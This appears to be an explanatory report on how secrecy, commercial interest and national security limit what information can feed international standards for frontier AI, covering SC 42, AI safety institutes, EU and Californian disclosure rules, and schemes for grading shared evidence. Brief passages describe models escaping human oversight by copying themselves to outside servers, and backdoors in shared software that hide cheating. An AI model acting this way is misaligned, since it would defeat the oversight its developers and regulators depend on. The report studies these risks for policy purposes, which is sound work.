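# Information-Sharing Constraints in International Standard-Setting for Frontier AI

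## What international AI standards are and who writes them

A standard is an agreed written rule or method, such as the required dimensions of a shipping container or the way a laboratory measures lead in drinking water. International standards for frontier AI would cover the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, some of which may be able to help a user attack a computer network or build a weapon. These standards could define technical terms, describe how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and specify how well a company must protect the model from theft. Drafting them requires technical information. A few companies and governments hold much of it, and some of it could help someone cause harm. How much of this information can be shared across borders, and in what form, therefore limits what a standard can contain.

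Most standards start out as voluntary. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes how they become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation. Typically, a law sets a general goal, such as requiring developers to manage the risks of their systems, and a standard supplies the detail. The European Union's AI Act works this way. European standards bodies are writing standards to accompany the Act, and once the European Commission has officially published a standard's reference, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its approach is sufficient. Contracts can have a similar effect when a government department buys only from certified suppliers. The details that specialists agree on in a technical committee can therefore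 bind companies that took no part in it.

### Why countries want common ones

Test results depend heavily on how testers set up the test. *Updates on AISI's work*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives an example from 2026. Evaluators usually cap how much computation an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps on its own) may use on a problem. When the institute raised the cap, both the capability it measured and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier changed. Two governments could test the same model with different caps and get different but correct results, whereas a common method would make their results comparable.

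Agreeing on test methods would also save work. Tests of frontier models need scarce experts and a lot of computing power, and the British and American institutes have already pooled theirs to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. With agreed methods, countries could go further and adopt mutual recognition, accepting each other's test results or certificates without repeating the work.

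Another concern is that a developer facing strict rules in one country can train or release its model from a laxer one. If it publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone anywhere can run and alter a copy. Common standards narrow the gap between jurisdictions only if the laxer country also adopts them and gives them some force, because a voluntary text alone does not stop developers from moving their work there.

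### Four kinds of standard

Fort sorts standards by purpose, following a scheme by Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann. They list five kinds, but Fort uses four, merging measurement standards with those for product testing and performance because the two overlap so much for frontier AI.

| Kind | What it settles | A frontier AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational and terminology | What words and concepts mean | A definition of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model |
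| Process and management | What an organisation must do, and who in it is responsible | A plan for responding to an incident and recovering from it |
| Measurement and product testing | How to measure a property, and sometimes what result is good enough | A procedure for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack |
| Interface and networking | How systems from different makers work together | A protocol through which agents from different developers exchange requests |

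In 2024 the standards bodies had made the most progress on the topics at the top of this table. They had started with vocabulary, mostly for AI in general rather than for frontier models, and were moving on to management. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, had issued guidance on risk, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's plan for international standards, which Fort summarises, similarly listed terminology, shared testing practices and incident response among the topics that were urgent and ready for standards. It left others, including interpretability (techniques for explaining how a model arrives at its output), until the science was further along.

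The order makes sense because specialists can agree on a definition mainly by debating its wording, but to agree on a test they need to know how real models behave under it. The categories are not always clear, though. Fort's example of an interface standard is a set of shared interpretability methods, which seem more like a way to examine a model than to connect it to anything. NIST also did not think these methods were ready.

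Thresholds and security requirements are important subjects that each span more than one row. A threshold is a level of computing power or capability at which extra duties begin. To write one, a committee has to define the quantity, say how to measure it, and list the duties for a developer whose model crosses the threshold, and these tasks involve three of the four kinds. Security requirements also span several kinds, because protecting model weights involves staff procedures, tests of the defences and hardware design. Both subjects need separate treatment because of the information they require. For a threshold, the evidence for choosing one value over another is hard to share. Drafters of a security requirement need to know how an attacker would get in, and publishing that information would help attackers.

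### The formal standards bodies

The most active AI standards body is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), known as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO and IEC are private, non-governmental organisations with national members. Each country takes part through one institution, usually its national standards body, and has one vote. In August 2024, by Fort's count, the committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers. It had published 31 standards and was developing 35 more.

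SC 42 starts work on a topic when a member proposes it and enough of the others see a need for it. Experts then draft a text in a working group, and the national members comment on it and vote. Decisions require consensus, which in ISO and IEC practice means that no important party maintains its opposition on a substantial point; it does not require unanimity. In the main ballot, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. This procedure helps standards win acceptance, but drafts go to every delegation, including the American and Chinese ones, so the committee can hardly base a requirement on facts that only some members may see.

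The process is also slow. Members typically revise a standard every five years, although the committee may start a revision at any time. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that, in its narrow set of cyber tests, the length of the tasks frontier models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. A test method written around one year's models could be obsolete well before its first scheduled review. Fort also objects that most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall, even for people who only want to read them, because the two organizations fund their work partly by selling the texts.

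Other bodies matter for narrower reasons. The European Committee for Standardization and its electrotechnical counterpart, together CEN-CENELEC, cooperate with ISO and IEC, and their standards matter because of the AI Act. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has an established standards arm, but its participants come disproportionately from the United States. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, runs preparatory groups on AI and an annual summit. Fort cites critics who say the ITU's procedures are too lax to keep out weak or politically motivated proposals. Some large American companies have stopped taking part. Fort concludes that ISO and IEC are the better prospect, which seems fair on legitimacy and procedure, but neither has much AI expertise of its own. Their national members are generalists who consult domestic industry,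 which can end up steering them.

### AI safety institutes and the Network

Governments have built a second set of institutions that do have the expertise. An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests and studies advanced AI, whatever its official name. Britain set up its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Most of these institutes have no formal role in standards. The American one had such a role from early on, and Fort argued in 2024 that the British one would need a wider mandate and more staff to take on the same role. Fort also proposes three groupings of countries that could write standards together.

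The institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The idea came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union committed to promoting international standards. The Network began work that November in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. By February 2026 the members had adopted the present name, which drops "safety" and describes most of their work. They have run joint tests of AI agents, and in July 2026 they met again in Seoul to continue outlining best practice for evaluations.

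The Network is useful to standard-setting before the formal process begins, because a small group of technical institutes can try out a method on real models and hand over something that already works. Fort suggests that the institutes draft first and that SC 42 later turn the result into an international standard. The Network is not itself a standards body, as it holds no ballots and its guidance on testing has no formal standing.

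### How things stood in late 2026

Political demand for standards rose sharply in September 2026. On 21 September, the developer OpenAI asked for national and international standards that complement each other, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also argues that the United States should lead the effort. The next day, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

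Britain responded on 12 October with the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute judges that recent progress has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, especially because risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It proposes to work out new practices with developers and others, and expects that these could later inform formal technical standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. This approach avoids the limits of the institute's mandate and the slowness of the formal bodies, but a developer can decline to take part if it dislikes a practice or does not want to reveal the information needed to define it.

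The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It took the latest name because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The center tests advanced models, and its name still includes standards. NIST, the Commerce Department agency where the center began, lists testing, evaluation, and the development of guidelines and standards among its own tasks on its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026).

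Control over the center is less settled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to manage CAISSI with him, and that three senior CAISSI staff would move to the White House. This matters to foreign partners that share sensitive results with CAISSI because it could affect who in the US government sees them.

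Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body in a July 2026 essay, which set off the talks between the three companies, according to CNN reporting cited by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan lists its expected tasks as setting standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certifying outside auditors.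 Nobody has yet said how it could penalize a member that breaks the rules.

The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The AI companies at first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In October, however, the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, reads it as a path towards self-regulation.

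### Who holds the information

An authority run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have one advantage over SC 42 and the institutes. Its founders already know how their models score on dangerous tasks, which techniques bring out the best performance, and where their defences have failed. Most delegates who vote on an ISO standard know none of this, and the institutes know some of it, with the companies' permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed this missing power among the gaps in British law.

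Companies have commercial reasons to withhold information, since a detailed account of how they test a model can reveal to competitors how they built it. They also have reasons that a safety-minded regulator would share, because a full description of a test for a dangerous task can teach someone to do the task, and a list of weaknesses in a company's security can help a thief. Governments withhold information too. What their intelligence services know about attacks on AI companies would help justify a security standard, but releasing it could expose how they found out.

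## Listing the information a standard requires

Companies and governments both have reasons to withhold information, so a drafting committee should work out exactly what it needs before asking for anything. It can start from a draft requirement and list every fact or document needed to write, apply or check it.

Suppose a committee is considering the following rule. Before a developer releases a model, it must test whether the model can break into a simulated company network without human help, and it must allow the model at least a fixed amount of computation on each attempt. The rule depends on four groups of information:

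- Supporting evidence is the facts that justify a requirement. Here the committee would want to know how often models succeed with different amounts of computation, and how much computation a real attacker could afford.
- The text of the requirement is the wording itself, including the fixed amount and a definition of "without human help".
- Test materials are the questions, tasks, tools and scoring rules that testers use to check a model. For this rule they include the simulated network and the weaknesses its designers planted in it.
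- Compliance evidence is what a developer shows to prove that it meets the standard, such as logs of the test and a record of which version of the model it tested.

The countries drafting the rule need its text and enough of the supporting evidence to judge whether the fixed amount of computation is sensible. They do not need the planted weaknesses, which matter only to testers, or one company's logs, which matter only to the regulator or auditor who checks that company. A country can therefore help write a standard without seeing most of what it would take to enforce it. Even the evidence it needs can often be shared in reduced form. For example, a graph of success rates against computation, without the models' names, might justify the fixed amount as well as thousands of pages of transcripts would.

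Writing a standard is harder to separate from enforcing it when the standard covers tests, because the AI safety institutes that try out a draft method on real models have to handle the test materials. The other countries only need to learn how well the method worked. Mutual recognition also makes the separation harder, because a country that accepts another's certificates may want to inspect some of the evidence behind them. However, it needs that access to rely on the standard, not to agree on the wording.

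### How the list changes with the kind of standard

| Kind of standard | Supporting evidence | Text of the requirement | Test materials | Compliance evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | How specialists and existing laws use a term | Definitions | None | None, except through other standards that use the terms |
| Management and incident reporting | Past failures, and practices that might have prevented them | Roles, procedures and deadlines | Audit checklists | Internal records and incident reports |
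| Testing for dangerous capabilities | How results vary with the test set-up | The method and its minimum conditions | Tasks, simulated environments and scoring rules | Full results, transcripts and the model version |
| Thresholds | How compute or test scores relate to dangerous abilities | The limit and how to measure it | None for compute; a capability test otherwise | Compute records or test results |
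| Protecting model weights | What attackers can do and which defences stop them | Defences, or the attackers a company must withstand | Tools and plans for trial break-ins | Security reviews and lists of unfixed weaknesses |

The table leaves out interface standards, since products from different makers can work together only if the makers all know the protocol.

Writing a management standard requires little secret information. The text could resemble the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which lists ten topics that a large developer must cover in a published safety framework, including how it responds to incidents, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. A committee could draft a similar list from the frameworks that companies have already published and from accounts of past failures. Anyone checking whether a company follows its framework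 needs much more information, such as the unpublished test results behind a decision to release a model. Companies can use some of the same paperwork for several regulators. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the AI evaluation group wrote for an imaginary developer, draws on both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act.

The text of a threshold can be little more than a number. SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts later fine-tuning towards the total. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the EU's safety duties start at 10²⁵ operations, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A developer can tell from its own records whether a model passes either threshold. But a committee choosing between them would need to know how dangerous abilities grow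 with training compute in models from several companies, ideally including unreleased ones.

California will face this problem when it reviews the definitions in SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. But SB 53 does not require companies to send the department any data for the review.

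### Proposals for what developers should disclose

Researchers listed useful disclosures before today's reporting duties took effect. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts the information into three categories and proposes recipients for each. Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, training data and compute. Information on risks and harms, and on what a developer does to reduce them, would also go to independent experts and to other developers that shared the same kind of information.

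Their appendix on cybersecurity shows how this would work. Only governments would see a list of known vulnerabilities in the software and hardware a developer uses. Governments, experts and participating developers would receive complete reports of break-ins that exposed model weights. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a capability and a safety measure, so it is unclear who should receive information about it. The scheme also lets a developer tell some government bodies more than others, but it does not specify what a foreign government should receive.

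The categories broadly matched those in a 2023 US executive order, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, draws the line between the public and a company's home government. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to be open about how they manage risks, and to give trusted bodies the details that were too sensitive to publish. Belfield suggests eight things they could disclose before a training run begins:

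- when training should start and finish
- how much compute it should take
- what the training data contains, for example whether it includes biological sequences
- how capable the model should be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for unexpected capabilities and risks during training
- where the computing clusters are, who owns them, how much computing power they have and what energy source they use
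- what physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures are in place
- who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how long

Early notice would give evaluators time to plan. Governments could also check some of the items against each other, because the length of a run, its compute and the amount of data together roughly predict how capable the model will be. They would question a company that forecast a weak model from a very large run.

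Belfield argues that reporting would be little burden because a company planning such a run already has all this information. That seems right about the paperwork, but the commercial harm could be greater. Competitors can infer a company's release plans and spending from dates and compute, and a description of the data may show them how it gained an advantage. Belfield says only that someone must weigh the drawbacks of sharing these items against the benefits, which leaves open whether to publish them. Belfield is more definite about security, where a company would tell the public whether its protection was good enough to meet its commitments and give the details to its home government.

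### What regulators receive now

The most detailed duties come from the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies that sign the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, report to the European AI Office. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show that they comply with the AI Act in another way. The EU's rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

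Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

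The EU's AI Office receives the fullest of these reports, even though many of the models are American. Companies must submit them without redactions, except those that national security laws require. At least one regulator outside the United States therefore already holds much of the information a committee might want, although holding it does not give the AI Office the right to share it.

#### Training compute and data

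A developer knows how much compute it used and what data it trained on. If it rents its chips, the cloud provider knows some of this too. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the European market. The report describes the architecture, training method and data only at a high level, but the AI Office can request a detailed description of the architecture. The developer must also report findings that could change the overall risk, such as a technique that makes it much easier to spread a training run across many sites. Another chapter of the Code (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers the technical documentation that all providers of general-purpose models must keep up to date.

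California's SB 53 uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, but does not require them to report the figure. It also does not require the advance notice that Belfield proposes, since a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it deploys the model.

#### Capability results and elicitation

Before release, the developer holds most of the capability results, while outside evaluators and AI safety institutes hold the results of their own tests. The Code requires companies to give the AI Office all the results that help it understand a model's most serious risks. They must describe the tasks and the scoring, and compare the scores with human performance where they can. They must also supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request. The AI Office collects this information to check compliance, but the same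 results from several companies would also be good supporting evidence for a testing standard. Under SB 53, large developers publish only summaries of their risk assessments and results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

The Code also requires companies to bring in independent evaluators for most new frontier models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what these evaluators may need to see, including the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release.

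Testing continues after release, partly because developers give models new tools. Companies must normally update the Model Report every six months for their most capable models on the market. They must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, and usually cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. For released models, these findings could give a committee supporting evidence that it can cite openly.

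Test results mean little unless readers know the elicitation methods used. These techniques, such as giving a model tools or fine-tuning it for the task, bring out the best performance it is capable of. Developers and specialist evaluators hold most of this knowledge. The Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what likely attackers could do, and the Model Report describes the methods. Public disclosures contain less detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the requirement with what eight developers disclosed about models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1. The disclosures include flexible limits on computation in cyber tests. This detail shows that a company varied the conditions, but it is not enough for another tester to repeat the work.

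In their appendix on biosecurity, Kolt and colleagues propose sharing fine-tuning methods and other elicitation details with participating developers as well as governments. The developers could then test their models better, but might also learn how to make them more capable.

#### Safeguards and security

Safeguards are measures to prevent a model from doing harm, such as filters on its answers or training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. The developer knows how they work, and the people who try to break them, inside and outside the company, know where they fail. The Model Report describes every safeguard and its limitations. A company that publishes a summary of the report can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

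SB 53 likewise lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, say what kind of information they removed and why. A drafting committee can therefore find out that a piece of evidence exists and ask for a version it can use.

A developer and its data-centre suppliers know their security defences, but intelligence services may know more about the attackers. The Code requires a company to state which attackers it intends to withstand and explain how its defences achieve this, including how far they follow international standards. At a minimum, the company must plan for insiders and for a capable criminal group, which the Code describes as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up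 to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A standard could reuse this definition because it is public and reveals nothing about any company's defences.

The AI Office also receives reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. In California, large developers must publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, and can be fined if they do not follow it.

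#### Internal use and incidents

Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and outsiders rarely see how. To address this, California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries. New York will require similar reports. In the EU, the Model Report must describe how a company uses the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, but it is due only when the model goes on the market, so California officials may learn about some internal risks before EU regulators do.

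When a model is involved in an incident, the developer usually has the best record of what the model did, although victims or the police may notice the harm first. The Code requires a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. SB 53 allows fifteen days, and RAISE will allow 72 hours. Both laws require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

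The laws also differ on which incidents must be reported. SB 53 treats the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The Code requires a report within five days even if nobody is hurt. California might therefore never receive a report of a theft that does no immediate harm, although such a case would help justify a security standard.

These duties may soon expand. New York's new AI office can write rules requiring more information after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. In California, a September 2026 executive order directed state agencies to recommend ways to expand incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

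### Asking for too much or too little

Companies hold many useful facts, but a committee does not need everything that could be relevant. The Model Report would be a poor template for its requests, even though it covers most of the categories above. A Model Report is meant to help one regulator judge one developer's model, and it includes the developer's plans for the next six months and a full account of its defences. A delegate needs neither of these to vote on a test method, and many companies would refuse to let such material circulate among SC 42's national delegations.

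A committee can also get less information from a broad request than from a narrow one, because standards bodies cannot compel companies to answer. A company has less reason to refuse if the committee asks for a single graph and explains which number in the draft standard depends on it. Kolt and colleagues warn that even where the law compels disclosure, having to hand over safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

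Other committees might instead use only public data. This works for vocabulary, but if the standard sets a test or threshold, companies' choices about what to publish will shape it. When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. Moses goes further in a post on the forum LessWrong, saying that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats. The post offers little evidence, but nobody could rule this out from the published reports alone.

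For example, the resulting error could get into the rule about the simulated network. If companies published results only for small amounts of computation, the committee might think a low minimum was enough. Developers would then pass the test with models that a better-funded attacker could use to break into a real network.

If a committee cannot get the evidence for a number, it can say so in the draft and require developers to report the missing data before it settles on a final figure. SB 53 takes a similar approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, since acting too early can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave society exposed. An international committee would have to make sure the new evidence reached it in some form, because reports that stay with each country's regulator would not help it choose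 the figure.

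## Judging whether disclosure would do harm

Once a committee has listed the facts it needs, it can grade each one by the harm its disclosure could cause. Many, such as a definition of training compute or a deadline for incident reports, need little thought because they are of no use to an attacker. For the others, the committee has to ask who might misuse the fact and what they could find out without it. For example, a rival that can run a released model and measure its score learns little from reading that score in a committee paper.

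The company or institute that holds an item decides whether to release it, and the law may forbid some transfers regardless of grade. But a committee that has graded the item can ask for a version that the holder is likely to release.

### How disclosure causes harm

#### Proliferation

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses "proliferation" to mean the spread of information about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability, such as writing sophisticated computer code, serves both harmless and harmful ends. The brief covers what American and Chinese participants in unofficial talks can safely discuss, and it applies just as well to a standards committee that includes both countries.

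Sharing safety research can unintentionally spread AI capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards answers they prefer. The technique makes a model less likely to misbehave and also more useful to whoever runs it, so a developer that explains it to a rival helps the rival improve its model in both ways.

Tests for dangerous capabilities raise the same difficulty, because elicitation methods also show how to get a dangerous ability out of a model. Guest and Williams distinguish tests of offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build a bioweapon, from tests of evasive capabilities, which would help a model escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server its developer does not control. They would share methods for testing evasion more readily, since it is hard to see how a rival could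 use a model's ability to escape its own operators as a weapon against another country. But the two categories can overlap, since a model may need hacking skills to copy itself to someone else's server. Guest and Williams also concede that METR's methods for testing autonomous replication could help anyone build better AI agents.

#### Capability disclosure

Capability disclosure means revealing how strong a country's or company's AI is, rather than how to build it. Guest and Williams describe several ways it could weaken a country. A rival that knows the country excels at AI-enabled cyber defence can invest in better attacks, or compete in some other field. If the rival learns that the AI running a power grid is fragile, it can target the grid. A rival may also act more boldly once it is less uncertain about the country's capabilities.

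Even mentioning a precaution can reveal a capability. If a delegate says that a developer has started testing its models for a dangerous ability, the others may infer that the models could plausibly have it. They may draw the same inference from a sudden tightening of security. Outsiders might never notice some of these measures, such as limits on which employees can see certain information, so a remark in a meeting could be their first sign of a stronger model. The inference could also be wrong, because a cautious developer may start testing early. Guest and Williams add that a participant who keeps stressing AI-designed bioweapons may lead others to suspect recent progress in that area.

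A standard can reduce this problem by requiring the same precaution from every large developer, whatever its models can do. The precaution then reveals nothing about any one model. But if a rule applies only above a capability threshold, a company that starts to comply reveals that it has crossed the threshold.

A public safety warning can carry a similar signal. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it started a project to help defenders fix them. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release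 schedule. In a clearer case, rumours alone apparently redirected a competitor's research. OpenAI reported that it had begun a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

#### Other national secrets and sabotage

Some information is sensitive for reasons unrelated to AI capabilities. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of estimating how much damage AI-enabled cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure. Researchers would need to know that infrastructure in depth, so studying it jointly with a rival would reveal its weak points. An inspector who visits a data centre to check its computing power may also see its security systems. AI specialists could easily overlook harms like these, so a committee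 should also consult the people who run the infrastructure.

Working together can also create openings for sabotage. A partner might hide a backdoor in jointly written software, including one that lets the partner pretend to comply with an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying people who find flaws in it, which would make a backdoor riskier to plant. Exchanging drafts of a standard does not create this danger, but giving foreign testers access to a model or test system might.

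#### Loss of companies' trust

A disclosure that helps no attacker can still do damage if it angers the company that supplied the information. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that a company may stop cooperating with an institute that shares the company's secrets too widely. Where the law does not compel the company to share, the institute would lose access to its information and might not even know what to ask for, and work on standards would suffer.

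The harm done by sharing information over a company's objection depends on the institute's powers. The EU's AI Office can require companies to hand over test results, whereas the British institute relies on companies' goodwill. A British official therefore has reason to respect a company's objection even when the official thinks the information is harmless.

### Sorting information to share with allies

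Thurnherr proposes a scheme for British and American institutes deciding what to share with the rest of the Network. It starts with information that would be useful to share because it builds trust, expertise or agreement among the members. The institute then asks two questions:

- Is the information potentially sensitive or proprietary?
- If it leaked, could it advance capability research or increase national security risks?

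If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is a clear yes, the institute withholds the information from the Network for now. If neither is a clear yes but at least one is uncertain, the institute decides case by case according to its country's priorities.

| Tier | What the institute does | Items |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Shares with the Network | Lessons on running an institute; research agendas; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
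| "Gray area" | Decides case by case | Early safety and evaluation research; pre-release test results, once the model is out; results of tests on released models; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed test methods |
| "High trust" | Withholds from the Network, but may share with a trusted ally | Pre-release test results, before the model is out; access to unreleased models; reports of cyberattacks on AI companies; model weights, private datasets and algorithmic secrets |

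Vocabulary and management standards need little information beyond the first row. For a testing standard, a committee can discuss which models to test and how to interpret the results without much risk, but the tasks and elicitation methods belong in the second row. Evidence for a security standard often belongs in the third row, although Thurnherr accepts that the Network could receive less detailed reports of cyberattacks.

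A test result's grade also changes from "high trust" to "gray area" once the model is on the market, because competitors can then test the model themselves. Before release, a leak could deprive the company of a commercial advantage and, in Thurnherr's view, could help a geopolitical competitor threaten the British or American lead.

### Sorting areas of work to share with rivals

The scheme by Bucknall and colleagues is for countries that do not trust each other, and it grades areas of joint work rather than individual items. They ask whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. They apply these questions to four areas:

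| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI, such as how much compute a training run used | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the parties only check claims they all know already | Possible, including details of chips and data-centre security | Backdoors that hide cheating |
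| Protocols: agreed procedures and best practices | Unlikely when they record established techniques | Minimal when everyone has the same knowledge | Avoidable by leaving out national security topics | No direct access to AI systems, but countries may steer the rules to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Less likely, since all partners can use it | Possible if it builds on national systems; unlikely for general testing software | Misuse of computing power, and tampering |
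| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Unlikely directly, though a hard test can become a target for developers | Possible through elicitation methods | Likely for cyberattack tests, but not for tests of bias | Small for shared datasets; larger for joint tests that give access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against trying the latter two. This seems encouraging for the text of an international standard, which is itself a protocol, but much less so for the unpublished evidence behind a number in that text. The conclusion about protocols assumes that the partners are writing down what they already know, and standards for frontier AI are difficult because the partners know different things.

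Rivals can share sensitive information when they can limit what it reveals. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Few AI safety techniques can be explained with so little disclosure about the systems they protect. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so a country knew in advance how much detail its rivals would see. A committee can similarly agree on the level of detail before anyone hands over evidence.

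### One test result at four levels of detail

Suppose an AI safety institute has tested an unreleased model on the simulated company network, and the drafting committee wants to use the result in setting the minimum amount of computation. The two schemes suggest different answers depending on how much the institute would reveal and to whom.

| What the institute would reveal | To an ally in the Network | To a rival |
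|---|---|---|
| The draft method worked, with no details about the model | Share | Share, if this does not reveal that a new model exists |
| A graph of success rate against computation, combining several unnamed models | Decide case by case, after asking the companies | Wait until the models are out, since the graph shows roughly how strong the best models are |
| The named model's score | Withhold before release, except perhaps from one close partner; decide case by case afterwards | Withhold before release; afterwards, the rival can measure much of this itself |
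| The tasks, transcripts and elicitation methods | Share only with a trusted partner that needs them, such as one running a joint test | Withhold even after release |

Read strictly, Thurnherr's categories would put all pre-release results in the top tier until release, but Thurnherr also says detail matters and recommends dividing the categories further. The second row is the most useful to the committee, which needs only the graph to set its minimum.

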